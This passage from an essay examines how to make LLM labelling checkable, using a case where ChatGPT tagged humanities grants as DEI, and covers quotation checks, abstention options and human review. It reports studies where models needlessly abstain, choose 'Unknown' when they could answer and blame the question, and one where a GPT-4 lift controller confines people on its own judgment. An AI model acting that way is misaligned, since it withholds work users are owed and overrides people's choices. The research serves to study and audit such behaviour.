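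They point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators have tested it. Understanding a system is also not enough to make people trust it. If a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs lowered a patient's chances of getting one because the patient drove a red sports car, people who understood the system would trust it less.

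Their main analogy is with courts. An appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what actually motivated her. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be an exception. Discrimination looks like another, since a lender that rejects someone because of her religion has wronged her even if her debts would have justified the rejection.

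The analogy also fits agencies less well than courts. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court noted that an appeals court may uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. It refused to treat agencies the same way, because Congress had given the choice to the agency and a court could not make it for the agency. A court can therefore uphold an agency's decision only on a justification that the agency itself gave.

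The Florida experiment raises a further difficulty, because justifying one decision proves little if most decisions have a true and simple reason available on either side. Babic and colleagues cite the experiment as research on putting justifications into practice and do not discuss this problem. But they also look beyond single cases, describing a kidney queue in which 50 older White patients in poor health are all ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. Someone might justify one patient's place in that queue, but would find it very hard to justify the whole order.

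They also doubt that a machine should write the justification, because they think people should decide which moral principles apply. Their argument might support an agency that used an unexplained model and then defended its decisions with reasons its own officials had worked out, but it doesn't support an agency that lets the model supply the reasons too.

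## Designs that make a model's decision checkable

Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", contained an undefined term, set no threshold and allowed only two answers. Someone could rebuild it so that an outsider can check most of what the model writes. Suppose a librarian is cataloguing the same humanities grants and wants to record which of them paid for DEI work, with no money at stake. (A better question would not have made the cancellations lawful.)

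### From one question to three

The librarian first has to choose a meaning. She defines DEI work as activity intended to increase the participation of people from groups that institutions have historically excluded. Others would define it differently, but they can now read her choice and dispute it. She then splits the definition into narrower questions:

1. Does the application state an aim of increasing the participation of a named group, for example as students, staff or audience?
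2. Does the work plan or budget include an activity that serves this aim?
3. Is the history, religion or culture of a particular group the subject of the project?

A line of ordinary code applies the label "DEI work" if the first two answers are "yes". The third answer goes into the catalogue but does not affect the label, so the model can record a project's subject without treating it as an aim.

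The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes two grants that ChatGPT labelled "DEI", one for a book about American women in Paris and the other for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. The label was apparently based on whom the projects were about. Going by the court's descriptions, both grants would get a "yes" only on the third question.

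Defining "DEI" prevents ambiguity collapse because the model no longer chooses the term's meaning. Splitting the question makes unsupported matches easier to spot. ChatGPT flagged the flap books for "promoting inclusivity in digitization", which doesn't identify a group and so can't justify a "yes" to the first question. Neither step stops a model from inventing an aim, and more questions create more chances of error. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three answers are right for about 86% of grants (0.95³).

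The new questions are still vague in places. "Local residents" may or may not be a named group, for instance.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

One way to find the remaining loose wording in a rule is to have several readers apply it and see where they disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) automated this by using five open models as the readers. The models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations followed each of 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

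The researchers then took five rules that produced a lot of disagreement and had one model apply each of them under twelve different instructions, such as to read the rule narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement about a conversation as entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the twelve readings that gave a particular verdict. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all twelve agree, 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split six to six. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for the ones that lowered D. The table shows three of the rules, with D averaged over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

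| Original: a response must... | Rewritten: a response must... | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

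Disagreement fell sharply, but the first two rules also became less demanding. A strict reader could say a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it does not oppose torture, but the recipe plainly obeys the new one. Much of the drop in disagreement may come from ordinary conversations like this. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change of meaning in the versions shown here. He et al. still warn that the method does not guarantee that a rule keeps its author's intent.

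Agreement is also easy to get with a bad rule. If the librarian changed her first question to "Does the application contain the word 'inclusive'?", every reader would agree, and the whaling museum that promised an "inclusive" exhibition would get a "yes". She therefore needs a sample of grants that people have labelled to check whether a new wording makes the answers better as well as more consistent.

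An easier option is to keep the rule as written and tell the model how to interpret it. This usually reduced disagreement among the five models, though how much depended on the rule. Without such an instruction, the models on average tended to read rules broadly. If ChatGPT had the same tendency, it would have read the already broad phrase "relate at all" even more broadly.

### The case for leaving a term open

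Exact rules can give the wrong result in cases their writers did not foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, would also keep out an ambulance. The librarian's questions have the same weakness. An oral history project might train and pay Navajo interviewers without stating this as an aim. The answer to her first question would then be "no", even though the project fits her definition. Applicants who learn the rule can also add or remove the decisive sentence without changing the project.

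Lawmakers sometimes leave terms open on purpose. He and colleagues note that people who disagree about details can still vote for a broad standard, which can also adapt to new circumstances, although it takes more work to interpret and enforce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that an open term makes people think. They cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's discussion of streets with few signs and markings, where some evidence suggests that drivers slow down and have fewer accidents because they have to pay attention to one another.

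These benefits depend on people doing the thinking. In one demonstration by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After hearing about a virus lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that confinement might do more harm than good. "Harm" was open enough to support both decisions, and no court or committee chose between them. Nobody debated what "DEI" meant for each row of Fox's spreadsheet either, so leaving the term open brought little benefit.

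Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose several ways to keep an open term open when a model applies it:

- Developers could train models to recognise that a question has several readings, and to list them or ask which one the user means.
- An organisation could run several paraphrases of its policy and send any case with conflicting verdicts to the people who write the policy. They credit this idea to a talk by Dave Wilner.
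- A model could compare a new case with past decisions, as a common-law judge does, instead of applying an abstract definition.
- The screen could show several possible labels side by side, with a short rationale for each.

They offer these designs as sketches and do not test them. The paraphrase method would produce some false alarms, because swapping synonyms alone can change a judge's verdict. It would also miss any reading that all the paraphrases share. Comparison with past cases could lead models to match superficial features, as examples did in the Bluesky study.

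The librarian could sensibly have the model find the passages about participation and a named person decide whether they amount to DEI work. That keeps the argument about meaning among people, but it only works if the passages are real and complete.

### Quotations that code can find

The model should receive the whole application, whereas ChatGPT received only a short description. A fuller document leaves the model less to guess. But it also contains more true details that could be used to justify a weak "yes", and applicants write to persuade. The librarian therefore requires an exact quotation for every "yes", and a program searches the application for it.

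*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a similar check in a system that assesses whether a research paper's contributions are new. If the model decides that earlier work refutes a claim of novelty but the program cannot find the supporting quotation, the verdict automatically changes to "cannot refute". The librarian should change an unsupported "yes" to "unverified" rather than "no", because a bad quotation is not evidence that the aim is absent. OpenNovelty also accepts approximate matches, and if the matching is loose enough, it could accept a quotation that leaves out a "not".

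A search for a model's quotation in its source can fail even if the model did not invent the words. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals matched their source exactly. Some of the others failed because the database stored quotation marks differently from the model's output.

A search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but not that it supports the claim attached to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often real quotations also support their claims. They gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions about them, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the quotations, allowing for small differences in formatting, and another model judged whether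 they supported the whole claim. The table shows percentages of each model's claims.

| Model | Has a verified quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

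Claude Opus 5 quoted the guidelines almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer it recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. The last column shows that most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines, so the usual fault was quoting too little rather than inventing a claim. When the researchers told the models to make their quotations support every point, most improved, but some claims still lacked full support.

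The model that judged support agreed well with two of the researchers on 70 cases (0.86 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers had drawn every question from the guidelines, so quotations may be worse when the document contains no answer.

*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) includes a prompt for extracting the shortest passages that make sense alone. Short passages are easy to read but can lose a condition or a negation. The librarian would do better to have the model quote whole sentences and to display the surrounding paragraph.

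Checking quotations is therefore a good way to catch invented details, but it does little to catch matches that the quoted text doesn't support. A program would find "municipal government officials" in the description of the plastics history, but those words don't mean the project is DEI work. The program would also miss a contrary passage that the model left out. For a "no" answer there is no passage to quote, so someone has to test negative answers by reading a sample of the applications.

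Even a real and relevant quotation does not show what produced the verdict, especially if the system looked for the quotation afterwards. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) examines systems that write an answer first and then attach the most similar passage. It cautions that this passage may not be the most faithful evidence for the answer.

### Two ways of not answering

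The librarian adds two possible answers to each question. "Not enough information" means that the application lacks a fact the model needs, such as a budget. "The criterion does not settle this" means that the facts are there but the question does not decide the case. If the model gives the first answer, she needs to find a document. If it gives the second, she needs to improve the question or make the decision herself.

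A single category for all unresolved cases would hide this difference and could also include software errors. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, such as "conspiracy" and "trolling". They ran each of three prompts six times per text. Across the three prompts, 533 results were "inconclusive", and the researchers examined why.

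| Cause | Basic prompt | Two examples per category | Definitions, guiding questions and one example per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the wrong format | 0 | 337 | 0 |
| No response | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Incomplete text | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Other problems with the classification | 0 | 119 | 29 |
| Total | 13 | 476 | 44 |

Most of the 533 "inconclusive" cases came from formatting. For example, the software rejected "Classification: Conspiracy" because it expected the category to come first. Only nine came from incomplete text, the cause the label might suggest.

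Some of these formatting errors were sensible answers. The published basic prompt offered six kinds of manipulation but no "none of these" option, and the software rejected outputs such as "Not Applicable" and "This text does not contain any manipulation". The study covers one older model and one subject, so its rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the librarian's program should record unreadable output as a technical failure and try again, and should never count it as the model's judgment.

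Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a definite answer of "true" or "false". Adding the option "Unknown" lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect, and one model generated the explanation that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

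The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated only the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but chose not to. The result only partly supports this, because guessing alone would score 50%. If a model could answer a share k of these questions and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.66, which makes k about one third. Abstaining on the other two thirds would have been reasonable wherever a wrong answer is worse than none.

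In the same study, when models were asked whether the fault lay with themselves or with the question, they chose the question in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. "Not enough information" can therefore be a fabricated justification too. The librarian can guard against this by making the model name the missing fact, then checking whether the application contains it.

Models also make the opposite mistake of answering questions that have no answer, which *AbstentionBench* (2025) studies. A fair trial of the rebuilt questions would include complete applications and copies with the relevant pages removed. She could then count unnecessary abstentions on the complete applications and unsupported answers on the incomplete copies.

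### Removing the quoted passage

The next step is to run each question several times. If the answers vary, the grant may be borderline or the wording unclear. Even when the answers agree, the reasons may vary, as they did when model judges repeated a verdict but kept changing the word count they cited. Repetition can expose an invented number, but it can't expose an error the model makes every time.

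To find out whether a quoted passage mattered, the librarian deletes it and runs the question again. Suppose the model answers "yes" to her second question and quotes a plan to recruit student interviewers from tribal colleges. These results are invented:

| Version of the application | "Yes" answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18 |
| Without the quoted sentence | 17 |
| Without an unrelated sentence of the same length | 18 |
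| Without the quoted sentence and a budget line for the same students | 4 |

The last row shows that the first deletion was not enough to rule out the quotation as a reason for the verdict, because the budget repeated the same information. If the model had still answered "yes" 17 times after she deleted every mention of the students, she would have good grounds to think that something else had produced the verdict.

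Deleting an unrelated passage serves as a control, since any change to a document can affect a model's answer. Even a clear result describes how the model tends to behave with this application, not what happened in one earlier run. It also does not show that the verdict is right, because a model may depend heavily on a passage that does not meet the criterion.

### Keeping the exact prompt

Repeating these tests requires the original input, the prompt, the settings and the model version. Fox's spreadsheets show why the record should link each answer to its own prompt. Fortune (2026) quotes a longer version of his prompt than the court does, with an extra instruction not to use "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the answer about the plastics history begins "This description highlights", and the one about veterans in West Texas begins "This initiative focuses".

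Fox may have added the sentence partway through because he was tired of those phrases, or ChatGPT may have ignored it. Which of these happened probably made little difference to the verdicts. But if he had changed the definition of DEI partway through, two similar grants could have received different answers, and an auditor would never find the reason without the prompt for each row. A complete record lets someone else look for every kind of fabrication, although it doesn't prevent any of them.

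### Whether reviewers check or defer

Finally, a person reads the source. This is the only step that can catch a real quotation that doesn't meet the criterion, and it depends on the reviewer checking the quotation against the criterion. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right. The German study of legal advice also suggests this. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot to think about, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

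*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the model's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. This supports showing the reviewer a highlighted sentence in its paragraph, which she can check in a minute, instead of a fluent summary that she could check only by reading forty pages.

Another method is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* adds that such methods have not made people better at telling when to rely on a model. A reviewer who trusts every answer less will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The librarian could still use the method on a sample to measure how often her reviewers' own judgments match the model's.

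Using a second model as the reviewer creates a different problem, because it may confidently reject correct work when given a long account of the procedure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this in some of the models it tested, across 4,551 trials of reviewing compliance work in which the evidence of any error was always visible. The long accounts did not make the models miss errors.

Human review is also the most expensive step. Suppose there are 1,162 grants, the number of spreadsheet rows cited for Fox's prompt, and that reading an application takes half an hour. Reading them all would take 581 hours. If the model labels 300 as DEI work, leaves 100 unresolved and answers "no" for 762, the librarian could divide her time like this:

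| What she reads | Grants | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations and surrounding pages for each "DEI work" label | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 hours |
| Whole application for each unresolved grant | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| Whole application for a random tenth of the "no" answers | 76 | 30 minutes | 38 hours |

This takes 138 hours, less than a quarter of the time. If she finds no mistakes among the 76, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate among the "no" answers is below about 4% (3 ÷ 76). Up to about 30 grants could still have the wrong label, which may be acceptable in a catalogue.

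Spending ten minutes on the model's chosen quotations would not be acceptable for cancelling grants, because a reviewer could miss the passage that would have saved a project. An agency should read the whole application for every grant it proposes to cancel. At half an hour each, reading applications for the roughly 1,477 grants on DOGE's lists would have taken about 740 hours, or two weeks for a team of nine.
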